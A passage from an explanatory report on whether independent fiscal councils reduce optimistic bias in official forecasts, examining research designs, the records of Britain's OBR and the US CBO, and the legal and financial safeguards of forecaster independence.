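The Commission staff warned that the slow recovery from the crisis might explain the new caution. The four countries with independent producers showed no such shift over the same years, which is weak evidence in the councils' favour. But the six countries, which include Ireland, supplied only 18 forecasts after the crisis. Cronin and McQuinn excluded Ireland from their study because its growth in some years was high enough to distort an average. One such year could account for much of the apparent caution.

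Other evidence also seems to favor independent producers. Jonung and Larch found no statistically significant bias in their forecasts, and Frankel and Schreger cite a study of Dutch budgets from 1958 to 2009 that found the plans unbiased on average. However, these countries might have had good forecasts even without independent producers. One way to check is whether private forecasters were also less optimistic about these countries. The table below averages Frankel and Schreger's country figures for 11 euro-area members with at least 12 years of growth-forecast data.

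| Average error in growth forecasts (percentage points) | Official | Private | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands, one year ahead | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Eight other countries, one year ahead | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands, two years ahead | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Eight other countries, two years ahead | 1.40 | 1.12 | 0.27 |

Official forecasts one year ahead were about half a percentage point less optimistic in the three countries with independent producers than in the others. But private forecasters were also about 0.4 points less optimistic about those three countries, so most of the difference arises because their economies fell short of everyone's forecasts by less. After subtracting the private forecasters' difference, the gap is 0.1 points at one year ahead and 0.2 at two. With only three countries in the independent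 group, this result is only indicative, but it suggests that the benefit of independent production is much smaller than the raw errors imply.

Nobody has yet done a proper statistical comparison of the two kinds of council. Beetsma and colleagues split councils by age, by whether a country had created its council under outside pressure, and by features such as legal independence, but they had too few councils to find reliable differences.

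### Why cause is hard to show

Countries choose whether to have a fiscal council, and those that choose one may already care about honest budgets. Sweden's official forecasts had already been too pessimistic for years when it set up its council in 2007. Comparing Sweden with Greece would therefore overstate the council's effect by including habits that came before it.

The timing of a council's creation can also make it look more effective than it is. Greece, Ireland and Portugal created councils between 2010 and 2012, after some of the worst forecast errors in Europe. Suppose a country overestimates its budget balance by 4% of GDP in a crisis, sets up a council, and then overestimates it by 1% in calmer years. Most of that improvement would have happened without the council.

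Other reforms arrived at about the same time. In 2011 the EU began reviewing national budget plans earlier in the year, and a treaty that took effect in 2013 required many members to write stricter budget rules into national law. Cronin and McInerney (2024), in *Institutional Quality and Official Budgetary Forecast Performance in EU Member States*, studied 24 EU countries from 2008 to 2019 and found that medium-term budgetary frameworks, the arrangements for planning a country's budget several years ahead, offset undue optimism. The effect tended to be strongest where forecasts were most optimistic. Researchers who don't account for these frameworks may attribute their effect to councils.

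The samples are also small. Beetsma and colleagues had only 100 forecasts of the primary balance from countries with a council, and forecasts made by different countries in the same year are not fully independent evidence, because the same shocks affect them all. A single bad recession can also dominate the average error. If a forecaster makes nine perfect annual growth forecasts and then misses a recession by five percentage points, the average error over the ten years is half a point, about as large as the official bias researchers are trying to explain.

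### What a convincing study would need

The ideal test would assign councils to countries at random, but no government would accept that. The next best option is to find what economists call an instrument, a factor that influences whether a country has a council but is otherwise unrelated to how well it forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues considered political and economic factors, including euro membership and the share of old people in the population, but found no suitable instrument.

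Researchers can also compare countries that created their councils in different years. Suppose one country sets up a council in 2010 and another waits until 2015. Between 2005–09 and 2010–14, the first country's mean absolute forecast error falls from 2.0 to 1.2 percentage points, and the second's falls from 2.0 to 1.7. The second country's improvement of 0.3 points is an estimate of how much the first would have improved without a council, so the council's estimated effect is the remaining 0.5 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of shocks that hit both countries equally. It still assumes that both countries would have improved by the same amount without a council.

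Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026) come closest to a convincing design in *Does oversight pay off?*, which applies this method to 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. Including Latin America helps because those countries faced no pressure from EU law to create councils. They found that councils meaningfully reduced forecast errors for growth, government revenue and government spending. Growth forecasts improved within two years, and budget forecasts after four to five.

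The delay before forecasts improve is evidence against a simple rebound from a crisis, which should show up at once. Metz and colleagues attribute it to ministries gradually learning to expect criticism. But other reforms also take years to work, and a country that creates a council after a fiscal crisis may well be developing differently from one that does not. The results of Metz and colleagues also conflict with those of Beetsma and colleagues, who found that growth forecasts were no more accurate.

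Metz and colleagues used a stronger design but tested accuracy, so their study does not settle whether councils reduce bias. A study could test this by tracking the gap between official and private forecasts before and after each council began work. This gap can be estimated more precisely than the official error. In Frankel and Schreger's data, the average official error for growth one year ahead was 0.47 points with a standard error of 0.49, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The average gap between official and private forecasts was only 0.16 points, but its standard error was 0.03, because a recession that surprises both forecasters cancels out. None of these studies tracks the gap as countries created councils at different times, or examines it separately for councils that produce forecasts and councils that assess them.

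The IMF advises many countries on their budget institutions. *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*, published by its Independent Evaluation Office in December 2025, also recommends more data-driven analysis of how well councils work in different kinds of country.

New EU rules may supply some of the data. Member states had until December 2025 to write a revised directive on independent fiscal institutions into national law, and the European Commission counted 31 such institutions in the Union that month. Grevesmühl (2025), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play*, found that in May 2024 some countries were much closer to meeting the new provisions than others. Two accompanying regulations also give the institutions a role that becomes compulsory only in 2032. Their participation in the first round of national plans varied, according to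 Commission slides from February 2026. Because countries will adopt the changes at different times, before-and-after comparisons will be possible, although governments that move early will again have chosen to do so.

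## How have the British and American budget offices done?

The OBR's forecasts have usually been more accurate than the Treasury's were before 2010, but those for several years ahead have still overestimated growth and underestimated borrowing. Outside forecasters have overestimated growth by almost as much. The CBO has been about as accurate as private forecasters. Independence gives both offices less reason to flatter the government, but they have still made mistakes that most economists made. Independence also does not free them from rules that require the OBR to take the government's plans as given and the CBO to take existing law as given.

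### The OBR's first 27 forecasts

*The OBR's forecast performance*, the OBR's nineteenth working paper, published in 2023, compared the 27 forecasts the office had made since June 2010 with the outcomes, with the Treasury's forecasts over the previous 20 years, and with those of outside forecasters. The OBR found little bias over the first two years of each forecast, but further ahead it had overestimated growth and underestimated borrowing.

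According to a July 2025 OBR update quoted by the financial news service MNI, the OBR's growth forecasts were on average too pessimistic by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, but too optimistic by 0.3 points two years ahead and 0.7 points five years ahead. Outside forecasters were on average too pessimistic by 0.5 points one year ahead and too optimistic by 0.6 points five years ahead.

The gap between the OBR and outside forecasters is about 0.1 points at both one and five years. In Frankel and Schreger's data, governments' one-year-ahead forecasts were 0.16 points more optimistic than those of private forecasters. The OBR's gap is smaller, but rounding could account for much of the difference.

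The OBR's one-year-ahead borrowing forecasts have had large errors that partly cancelled out. Conservative Way Forward, a campaign group that wants the government to stop relying on a single forecaster, converted the working paper's figures into pounds in *The OBR: A Straitjacket of Failure* (2023). It put the mean absolute error at £52.5 billion a year, or £25 billion excluding forecasts affected by the pandemic. Over the whole period, the OBR underestimated borrowing by a net £228.6 billion, or an average of about £19 billion a year.

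Much of that bias comes from the pandemic. In March 2020, just before the first lockdown, the OBR underestimated the coming year's borrowing by £258 billion, and a year later it overestimated borrowing by £108.6 billion, according to the campaign group's January 2023 evaluation of the OBR. Without those two years, the bias falls to roughly £8 billion a year, about a third of the mean absolute error. The group also added up the OBR's growth errors since 2010, which came to £558 billion. Because that total adds errors regardless of their direction, it would rise every year even for an unbiased forecaster.

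### Was the Treasury worse?

The Treasury said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the HM Treasury*, that the working paper had found the OBR's forecasts of GDP and borrowing to be typically more accurate than the Treasury's own earlier forecasts. Laura Gardiner of the OBR told a UK Parliament committee that, leaving the pandemic aside, the OBR's forecasts had also tended to be less biased.

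The advantage depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. Dr Prieg, an outside witness at another UK Parliament hearing, said that the OBR outperformed the Treasury's earlier forecasts at one to three years but struggled at four or five. One reason, she said, was that it had to assume the government would follow its stated policy.

The OBR's first year-ahead growth forecast missed by 1.4 percentage points, slightly more than the Treasury's average miss of 1.3 since 1990, according to the journalist Conway in *OBR*. But a single forecast is very little evidence of how accurate the OBR is.

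The two records also cover different periods. The Treasury's 20 years include the financial crisis, and the OBR's 13 include the pandemic and the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Leaving out the pandemic but keeping the financial crisis would favour the OBR. The Treasury's one-year-ahead growth forecasts also had little bias to remove. Jonung and Larch found that their errors from 1987 to 2004 averaged practically zero.

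### The long overestimate of productivity

Productivity is the amount the economy produces per hour of work. Hours worked change slowly, so a forecast of growth five years ahead depends mostly on how fast productivity is expected to rise. British productivity growth fell sharply after the financial crisis. The OBR repeatedly forecast a recovery that did not happen.

A forecaster can easily make this mistake without wanting to please anyone. Suppose productivity grew by 2% a year for decades and has grown by 0.5% a year since a crisis. A forecaster that treats the slowdown as temporary will predict a return to 2%, miss by 1.5 points, and make the same prediction a year later. *Improving forecasting accuracy at the OBR*, a submission to Parliament by economists at Oxford, argues that the OBR has made large, systematic errors since 2010 and that a method designed to adjust quickly after an unexpected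 shift would have forecast productivity better. But a forecaster that adjusts quickly may mistake a bad year or two for a permanent change.

The OBR made a large downgrade to its forecast of productivity growth in 2017 and largely kept to that judgement for eight years. Thwaites and Christensen (2025) pointed this out in *Trend setters*, shortly before the OBR lowered the forecast again, by 0.3 percentage points, in November 2025. The underlying trend is now forecast to rise from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). The BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* covers the changes to the GDP growth forecasts.

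| Forecast GDP growth (%) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBR, March 2025 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| OBR, November 2025 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The revision follows the pattern in the OBR's earlier forecasts, which were too pessimistic about the current year and, by the OBR's own later judgement, too optimistic about the years after.

A downgrade of 0.3 points a year leaves GDP about 1.5% lower after five years. British governments collected £1,139 billion in 2024–25, so if revenue falls in step with GDP, the loss is about £17 billion a year. Allan Monks, an economist at JP Morgan quoted by Schomberg of Reuters, had put the cost higher, at about £9 billion for every tenth of a point. On either estimate, the loss is larger than the Chancellor's margin for meeting the fiscal rules, which was just under £10 billion in March 2025.

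A forecaster trying to please the Chancellor would not have made that change just before her Budget. The latest data did not require the OBR to act then either; Thwaites and Christensen thought the figures contained, if anything, some good news about productivity.

The OBR was probably late to lower its growth forecasts, however. City AM's *OBR to downgrade growth forecasts 'in every year' to 2030* reported that leading forecasters in London's financial district expected growth of between 0.9% and 1.4% in 2026, when the OBR's forecast was still 1.9%. Outside forecasters had been as optimistic as the OBR about the medium term for most of the period since 2010, but by 2025 some had become less optimistic before the OBR did. The OBR may have waited for strong evidence because an official forecaster's revision can force a tax rise, while a bank's has no such consequence.

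### A £65 billion miss

In March 2024, four months before a general election and weeks before the financial year began, the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in 2024–25, or 3.1% of GDP. The government borrowed £152 billion, or 5.2%, which is a forecast error of +£65 billion for the budget balance. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) breaks down the causes, and *OBR forecast evaluation* (2026), by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, adds up their contributions.

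| Why borrowing was higher than forecast in March 2024 | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Policy changes after the forecast | +25 |
| Higher debt interest, from inflation and interest rates | +18 |
| Extra revenue, mostly from higher wages and employment | −19 |
| Forecasting error on revenue | +21 |
| Forecasting error on spending | +20 |
| Total | +65 |

Inflation and interest rates were higher than the OBR had expected. Britain has an unusually large share of debt whose cost rises with inflation, and this alone added £10 billion to debt costs. But inflation also pushed up wages, which brought in more income tax. The extra tax almost offset the extra debt costs, so the economy's direct contribution to the forecast error was close to zero. In its summary, the OBR attributes the differences largely to the energy price shock and the government's responses to it, which is convincing only if the responses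 caused most of them.

The largest part, £41 billion, was forecasting error, which is what remains after allowing for policy and the economy. The OBR overestimated income tax from the self-employed and corporation tax from small companies. It also expected departments to leave more of their investment budgets unspent than they did, and it underestimated central government grants by £5 billion. Total revenue came within £0.4 billion of the forecast, but only because the extra £19 billion from the economy offset most of a £21 billion overestimate.

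The OBR had nothing obvious to gain from these errors, and others made a similar mistake. Outside forecasters underestimated borrowing by an average of 1.8% of GDP, compared with 2.2% for the OBR on a comparable basis. Unlike the OBR, which had to assume the government would follow its stated policy, they were free to guess what a future government would do. The difference of 0.4% of GDP, or about £12 billion, is a rough guide to how much this assumption may have added to the OBR's error. Two years ahead, however, the outside forecasters did slightly worse than the OBR despite this freedom.

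### How a government can shape an independent forecast

The stated-policy assumption, which requires the OBR to take announced policy as given, keeps the OBR out of politics. If its staff could assume that a minister would break a promise, they would be forecasting the minister's behaviour as well as the economy, and every budget would start with an argument about their opinion of the government. But the assumption also lets ministers improve the forecast just by announcing a policy.

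The 2024–25 forecast became too optimistic in this way over several years:

1. In 2021 the government set limits on departments' spending, in cash, for the years up to 2024–25.
2. Prices then rose much faster than expected. The same cash bought less, while tax revenue rose with wages and prices.
3. The government raised the limits, but not by enough to make up for inflation. The OBR had to build its forecast on these limits, so it counted the higher revenue without the full cost of maintaining public services.
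4. In November 2023 and March 2024 the government cut National Insurance, a payroll tax, at an estimated cost of £19 billion in 2024–25.
5. After the July 2024 election, a new government increased spending by £26 billion, mostly for departments.

ICAEW notes that the Treasury already knew of about £10 billion of these spending pressures in March 2024 but had not told the OBR. Better disclosure could have fixed that, but not the rest, because the OBR still had to use the official spending plans. ICAEW reports a recommendation that the OBR should be explicitly allowed to forecast overspending by departments, as well as underspending.

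These figures cannot show whether ministers ever meant to keep to the limits, because a government will get the same forecast whether or not it intends to hold spending down.

Fuel duty is a simpler example. Stated policy was for the duty to rise with inflation, so the OBR included the extra revenue in its forecasts. Governments then froze the duty. The freeze announced in March 2024 removed £3.1 billion from the revenue that the OBR had forecast a year earlier for 2024–25.

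Promises are most useful to a government when its fiscal rule applies to a date that keeps moving. Suppose revenue is always 1,000 and departments need 1,010. The rule requires a surplus in the third year of each forecast, so the government announces spending of 995 for that year. The forecaster takes the plan as given and reports a surplus of 5. As the year approaches, the government raises planned spending to 1,010 and announces 995 for a later year. It always passes the test but runs a deficit of 10 each year. The forecasts are therefore too optimistic by 15, even though the forecaster made no mistake about the economy and had no wish to help the government.

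The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) identifies a flaw in Britain's present debt rule. The government has to show debt falling by the third year of a rolling forecast, and the committee warns that it can do so by promising action it never takes.

Four recent forecasts suggest how much policy changes matter. The table below groups the OBR's explanations from its 2026 evaluation and its *Forecast evaluation report* (2023). Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

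| £ billion | 2022–23, forecast in March 2021 | 2022–23, forecast in March 2022 | 2024–25, forecast in March 2023 | 2024–25, forecast in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast borrowing | 107 | 99 | 85 | 87 |
| Later policy changes | +79 | +52 | +53 | +25 |
| Changes in the economy | 0 | +6 | −28 | −1 |
| Forecasting error and reclassification | −57 | −29 | +41 | +41 |
| Actual borrowing | 128 | 128 | 152 | 152 |

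Later policy raised borrowing in all four cases, and by more in the forecasts made two years ahead than in those made one year ahead. The OBR's own forecasting errors went in both directions. One would expect this pattern if policy changes cause much of the bias and forecasting mistakes mostly reduce accuracy, but four forecasts of two unusual years cannot prove that they do. Much of the new spending in 2022–23 paid for help with energy bills after Russia invaded Ukraine, and no government had planned to conceal it.

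Governments also break their spending plans outside emergencies. In its 2023 evaluation, the OBR says that governments often pencil in a rough total for future spending, then replace it with higher limits when they have to divide the money between departments. The October 2021 spending review alone added £39.5 billion to the OBR's forecast of departmental spending.

### The CBO, the White House and private forecasters

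The CBO's forecasts do not replace the administration's, so the two records can be compared directly over the same years. *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (CBO, 2025) assesses the office's two-year and five-year forecasts, some going back to 1976, and compares them with those of the administration and with two measures of private opinion, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Blue Chip consensus. In an older review of the same kind, the CBO judged its record comparable in quality with the Blue Chip consensus. By that account, the CBO's advantage was that it gave Congress a forecast that was about as good as those of private economists and did not come from the President.

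That alternative matters most when the White House forecast departs from other forecasts, as it did in 2025. *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*, by CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, reports that the CBO expected growth of 2.2% in 2026 and about 1.8% a year after that, close to the projections of the Federal Reserve and most outside economists. The White House budget office expected about 3% a year. *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts*, a comparison on the economics blog Econbrowser, also found the administration's forecast well above those of the CBO and private forecasters in the later years.

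If growth is 3% instead of 1.8% for three years, GDP ends up about 3.6% larger. Federal revenue was $5,235 billion in 2025, so if it rose in proportion, the government would collect almost $190 billion more a year, before inflation. An administration that uses the higher growth figure can propose that much more in tax cuts or spending without raising its forecast deficit.

The gap resembles the political optimism that Frankel and Schreger found in official forecasts, but it isn't proof of bias. The White House assumes that Congress will adopt the President's policies, and it may honestly believe that they will raise growth more than others expect. The CBO can also be the outlier. According to American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters*, the CBO's next projections, for 2026 to 2028, were gloomier than those of both the Federal Reserve and the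 White House. It won't be clear which projections were most accurate until the data for those years are available.

The CBO's latest budget error was pessimistic. Its June 2024 projection for the 2025 fiscal year, updated for later legislation, overestimated the deficit by $214 billion, or 0.7% of GDP (CBO 2026). Its average absolute error for the coming budget year has been 1.1% of GDP. More than half of the overestimate came from customs duties, which rose after President Trump imposed new tariffs. Excluding customs duties, the overestimate was 0.3% of GDP.

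These errors are much smaller than the OBR's error of 2% of GDP for 2024–25, partly because the CBO excludes the effects of later laws. Excluding the £25 billion of later policy changes would reduce the OBR's error to about £40 billion, or 1.4% of GDP, which is still poor but not far from the CBO's average error.

### The current-law baseline

The CBO has its own version of the stated-policy assumption. Its baseline projections show what would happen if current laws generally stayed the same and any scheduled changes in them took effect. In a July 2025 presentation, the CBO (2025) gave the example of the deduction for state and local taxes. People could deduct up to $40,000 of these taxes from their taxable income in 2025, but the law cuts the limit to $10,000 after 2029. The CBO therefore has to count the extra revenue from 2030, even if Congress seems likely to keep the higher limit.

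Congress uses the baseline mainly to see how much a bill would change the deficit compared with leaving the law alone. A baseline that included the CBO's guesses about future laws would be useless for this purpose, because part of the bill's cost would already be counted in it.

As a prediction, however, the baseline can be badly wrong for foreseeable reasons. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2025) included only legislation enacted by January 6, 2025. Many of the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025, so CBO had to project the higher revenue that would follow. Few people in Washington expected Congress to let them all lapse, and in July it extended most of them.

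Lawmakers can exploit the baseline by giving a tax cut an expiry date. A cut that costs $100 billion a year would cost $1 trillion over the CBO's ten-year period if it were permanent, but only $400 billion if it expired after four years. If Congress plans from the start to renew the cut, the $400 billion figure is misleading, even though the CBO has calculated it correctly.

The American rule is harder to abuse than the British one in one respect. A British chancellor can change the OBR's forecast by announcing a plan for spending in four years' time, whereas a president's plan does not change the CBO's baseline until Congress passes it into law. But if Congress writes an unrealistic expiry date into law, the CBO has to use it, just as the OBR has to use an unrealistic spending plan.

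### Errors that independence cannot remove

*Evaluating forecast accuracy*, an OBR paper on its own methods, contrasts professional judgement with "politically motivated wishful thinking". Professional judgement can also be too optimistic. The clearest example comes from the Federal Reserve, which has no budget to get through Congress.

*Persistent Overoptimism about Economic Growth* (2020), by the San Francisco branch of the Federal Reserve, compares Fed policymakers' initial growth forecasts for each year from 2008 to 2016 with the first official figures. The forecasts were too high in every year except 2010, and over the whole period they were too high by an average of 1.5 percentage points a year. The policymakers failed to foresee the recession, underestimated it once it had begun, and then kept predicting a faster recovery than occurred. One explanation in the paper is that forecasters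 naturally extrapolate from recent data. Many other forecasters were also too optimistic over the same years.

Forecasters make the same mistakes partly because they start from the same information. The OBR takes its assumptions about interest rates and energy prices from financial markets. In March 2023, markets implied that the Bank of England's interest rate would average 3.5% in 2024–25, but it averaged 4.9%. Any forecaster who relied on market prices would have made the same error, however independent they were. A new shock can also make a forecast out of date before it is published. The OBR had already finished its March 2026 forecast when conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. By October, higher inflation and interest rates had raised its forecast of borrowing, according to its news page (OBR, 2026).

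Frankel and Schreger's method of comparing official forecasts with private ones suggests that outside forecasters share most of the OBR's optimism about growth five years ahead, because 0.6 points of its 0.7-point bias also appear in their forecasts. But an independent office can also make honest mistakes that others avoid. In March 2023 the OBR expected inflation of 0.9% in 2024. The average outside forecast was 2.4%, and the outturn was 2.5%. In October 2024 the OBR forecast growth of 2.0% for 2025. NIESR (2026), a British research institute, reports that it forecast 1.2% at about the same time, and the outturn was 1.4%. The OBR had assumed that extra government spending would add about 0.6 points to growth, the same size as its error, but it could not tell whether that assumption was to blame. Competition from outside forecasters helps against such mistakes by giving the office a reason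 to recheck assumptions that few others accept.

Comparing rival forecasts gives little warning of an error they all share. The OBR's main defence against such errors is to publish scenarios, which show how the results would differ under other assumptions. In July 2020 it published three for the pandemic, and GDP followed a path between the central and optimistic ones. But the OBR used the same low inflation assumption in all three. Inflation rose far above it, and by 2024–25 public spending was £216 billion higher than in the central scenario and revenue was £180 billion higher.

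## What keeps an independent forecaster independent?

The law can make it hard for a government to dismiss a forecaster or withhold figures. But a parliamentary majority can usually change the law, and a finance ministry can leave a council short of money without doing so. Independence therefore also depends on how many politicians would object to such moves. Britain's OBR has survived exclusion from a major tax announcement and a serious mistake of its own, but Hungary's first fiscal council lost its staff within about two years of starting work.

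### Appointing and dismissing the leaders

A minister who can dismiss a council's leaders at will can influence their forecasts without giving instructions, because they know an unwelcome forecast could lose them their jobs. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, which put the OBR on a legal footing, limits this power. The Chancellor appoints the three members of the committee that runs the office, but only with the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Each term lasts five years, and nobody may serve more than two.

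The Chancellor can dismiss a member on grounds such as misconduct or bankruptcy, but only with the Treasury Committee's consent. That consent is the main protection, because the last ground, being "unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job, could cover almost any disagreement.

The Treasury Committee can veto a nominee, but it cannot make a Chancellor fill a vacancy. Richard Hughes, who had chaired the OBR for five years, resigned on 1 December 2025. The Treasury did not start recruiting until 20 February, according to a question put to a minister at a later parliamentary hearing, and it nominated a successor more than six months after Hughes resigned. The two remaining members ran the office in the meantime. The committee approved the economist Jonathan Haskel in July 2026, and warned that a future committee could fairly ignore a Treasury request to hurry.

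The governing party holds seven of the committee's 11 seats, so the veto protects the OBR from a Chancellor only if some of the Chancellor's party colleagues are willing to use it.

In the United States, the leaders of the House and Senate, not the President, appoint the CBO's director. The term is four years, and either chamber can vote to remove the director. The President does nominate the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress. In November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, for a 15-year term (Rosenberg, 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). The GAO had ruled that the administration repeatedly broke the law on withholding money, and its head has the authority to sue. Democrats called the nomination an attempt to avoid oversight. A long term makes an appointee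 independent of later presidents, but it would also keep a loyalist in office long after the president who chose him had left.

### Access to government information

Merola and Pérez found that outsiders who cannot see a ministry's figures tend to adopt part of its bias. The 2011 Act gives the OBR the right to access all government information it reasonably needs and to demand explanations from whoever holds it. Hughes told the Treasury Committee in February 2026 that he and his predecessor, Robert Chote, had both occasionally relied on the law to get information.

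A right to request information is of little use when the forecaster doesn't know what to ask for. In March 2024, for example, the Treasury did not disclose £10 billion of spending pressures to the OBR. Hughes said the OBR has more recently gained an explicit legal right to disbelieve departments' spending plans and use a more realistic figure.

The OBR also depends on the government for much of its forecasting work. In Chote's time, the equivalent of 125 full-time officials in the tax authority, the welfare department and elsewhere supplied material for the forecast, while the OBR had six people forecasting the economy. The OBR made the final judgements, and Chote considered the officials' expertise a strength.

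Douglas Elmendorf, the former CBO director, would prefer more distance between the OBR and the government. The CBO makes its own revenue forecasts, and about ten people spend at least part of their time on them. He told the Treasury Committee that he would give the OBR the money to do the same. He said its estimates might be no better, but they would be "more clearly separate from the Government's view". His analysts did talk to civil servants at the Treasury and the White House budget office, but he never spoke to the head of that office or to any political appointee, so that nobody had an opportunity to apply pressure.

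Producing the official forecast may be the best guarantee of access to data. A ministry that has to use a council's forecast needs the council to have good data. A council that only comments has to request figures that may help it criticise the ministry. Chote said access tends to cause more friction in countries where the council only comments. Tom Josephs, a member of the OBR's committee, told MPs that an office outside the forecasting process would not get the information the OBR gets.

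### A budget that ministers cannot cut

Laura van Geest, a former head of CPB, thinks a lack of money is a bigger danger than dismissal. She told the Treasury Committee that firing the head of a council is "very visible", but that underfunding is "the way to kill an organisation", because a council with too few resources can no longer do its work and then loses its reputation.

Funding is the weak point in the OBR's legal protection. Under the 2011 Act, the Treasury pays the OBR whatever "the Treasury considers appropriate" and sets the conditions. The Treasury therefore decides how many people the OBR can employ to assess the Treasury's own budgets.

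The same Act protects the government's auditors much better. The National Audit Office estimates how much money it needs and sends the figure to a parliamentary commission, which can change it before putting it to the House of Commons. The Treasury can only advise. Parliament could give the OBR the same arrangement.

The Treasury has not severely underfunded the OBR so far. After the June 2025 spending review, it agreed to hold the office's budget at its 2025–26 level in cash terms for two more years, according to the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). The office welcomed being able to plan ahead. But if prices rise by 3% a year, the same cash will buy almost 6% less by the end of those two years.

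The OBR's latest external review, led by Van Geest, recommended that a Chancellor considering a large cut to its budget should have to inform the Treasury Committee. The Chancellor could still make the cut, but it would be as visible as a dismissal. The review also found that the upkeep of the OBR's models was at risk because urgent work always takes priority. A fiscal council short of money could keep publishing on time for years while its models became outdated.

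The office of Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer opened in 2008 inside the Library of Parliament, which controlled its budget. Its first head, Kevin Page, published an estimate of the cost of the war in Afghanistan during that year's election campaign. The library then gave him about C$1.8 million instead of the C$2.8 million he had expected. Page protested publicly, opposition parties and the press supported him, and he eventually got the money back. A law passed in 2017 separated the office from the library.

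### A remit that excludes policy advice

The 2011 Act bars the OBR from examining alternatives to government policy, which makes it harder for a minister to accuse the office of pursuing its own agenda. The CBO estimates the effects of alternatives but never recommends one. Elmendorf recalled that people used to tell him nobody had elected him, and he agreed. When congressional leaders asked whether they could do something, he answered that it was up to them.

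Chote told the Treasury Committee that 42 of the world's roughly 55 councils make policy recommendations, so a ban on such advice is not essential to independence. A ban probably matters more for a council that produces the official forecast. If the OBR lowered its growth forecast and also recommended a tax rise, people could suspect that it had chosen the forecast to get the tax rise.

The ban also keeps useful information from the public. Van Geest's review suggested that the OBR publish a "standstill" scenario, showing what it would cost to keep public services as they are. Ireland's council already does this. Such a scenario would help expose spending limits that no government is likely to keep, but the OBR felt uncomfortable about publishing one.

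CPB discusses policy without taking sides by publishing booklets called *Promising policies*, which list possible measures and their likely effects. A party that wants to increase the labour supply, for example, can compare several tax changes. CPB makes sure that the booklets include measures that appeal to every kind of party.

A narrow remit must also leave the forecaster free to choose its methods. The Treasury writes the Charter for Budget Responsibility, which contains the fiscal rules and may specify when the OBR publishes its forecasts, but the Act does not allow it to specify how the OBR makes them. The House of Commons must approve any change to the Charter.

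### Comply or explain

The Charter states that the government intends to adopt the OBR's forecasts for the annual Budget, but British law does not require the Chancellor to accept them. A Chancellor who disagrees can explain why and present an alternative.

This arrangement prevents a minister from quietly substituting a more optimistic forecast. It works if an unconvincing explanation is embarrassing, as it was for the White House in 2025. The administration predicted that its tax and spending bill would greatly increase growth, while the CBO expected a very small effect. At least three outside groups made their own estimates, all close to the CBO's. Elmendorf told the Treasury Committee that the dispute did not help the administration's credibility, but Congress still passed the bill.

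### A duty to publish errors

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must assess the accuracy of its earlier forecasts at least once a year and appoint an outside reviewer at least once every five years. A hostile politician can quote any forecaster's mistakes, but a complete record lets readers check whether the errors all favour one side. The OBR also publishes its large errors, including its £65 billion underestimate of borrowing in 2024–25.

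Publishing a lot of detail also deters the government from hiding things in the forecast. Chote told the Treasury Committee he wanted the Treasury to know that no part of the public finances was "so boring and incomprehensible" that the OBR would ignore a trick there. He said the OBR would spend three pages explaining what was going on if necessary.

### Turning protections into a score

Economists have tried to measure how well equipped councils are. The signal enhancement capacity index draws on a theory in which voters see a deficit but can't tell whether bad luck or bad policy caused it. A council cannot change the policy, but it can give voters a clearer signal about the cause, and the index rates its capacity to do so. The OECD's Fiscal Advocacy Index focuses on a council's ability to promote sound public finances.

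Scores let researchers compare many countries, but they depend on which features the researchers include and how they weight them. Suppose an index gives one point each for a veto over dismissals, a right to information, a protected budget and published evaluations. The OBR would score three out of four, and so could a council with a protected budget but no right to information. An index of legal features also doesn't measure whether a government respects them. The OBR would have scored the same before and after September 2022, when the Chancellor announced the biggest tax cuts in 50 years without an OBR forecast.

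### The September 2022 mini-budget

On 23 September 2022, the UK Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which had offered to prepare one. This was legal because the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 required two forecasts a year but did not tie them to any particular announcement, and Kwarteng presented his package as a "growth plan" rather than a Budget.

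The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England had to buy government bonds to calm the market. Kwarteng lost his job three weeks after the announcement, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, resigned soon afterwards. Kwarteng's successor reversed most of the tax cuts. Hughes recalled that the OBR had to produce its next forecast so quickly that the report was only 60 pages long.

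The missing forecast was one of several causes of the crisis. The government planned to borrow for the tax cuts when interest rates were already rising, and pension funds that had invested with borrowed money had to sell bonds quickly, which pushed bond prices down further. Investors also had no independent estimate of the package's effect on the public finances, and the Chancellor appeared to be avoiding one.

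A new government closed the legal gap with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, which added a section to the 2011 Act. Before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the House of Commons, the Treasury must now request an OBR forecast that takes it into account. If the Treasury doesn't, the OBR must notify the Treasury Committee and publish its own costing as soon as it reasonably can. The Charter sets the threshold at 1% of GDP, or about £29 billion in 2024–25, so Kwarteng's package would have exceeded it.

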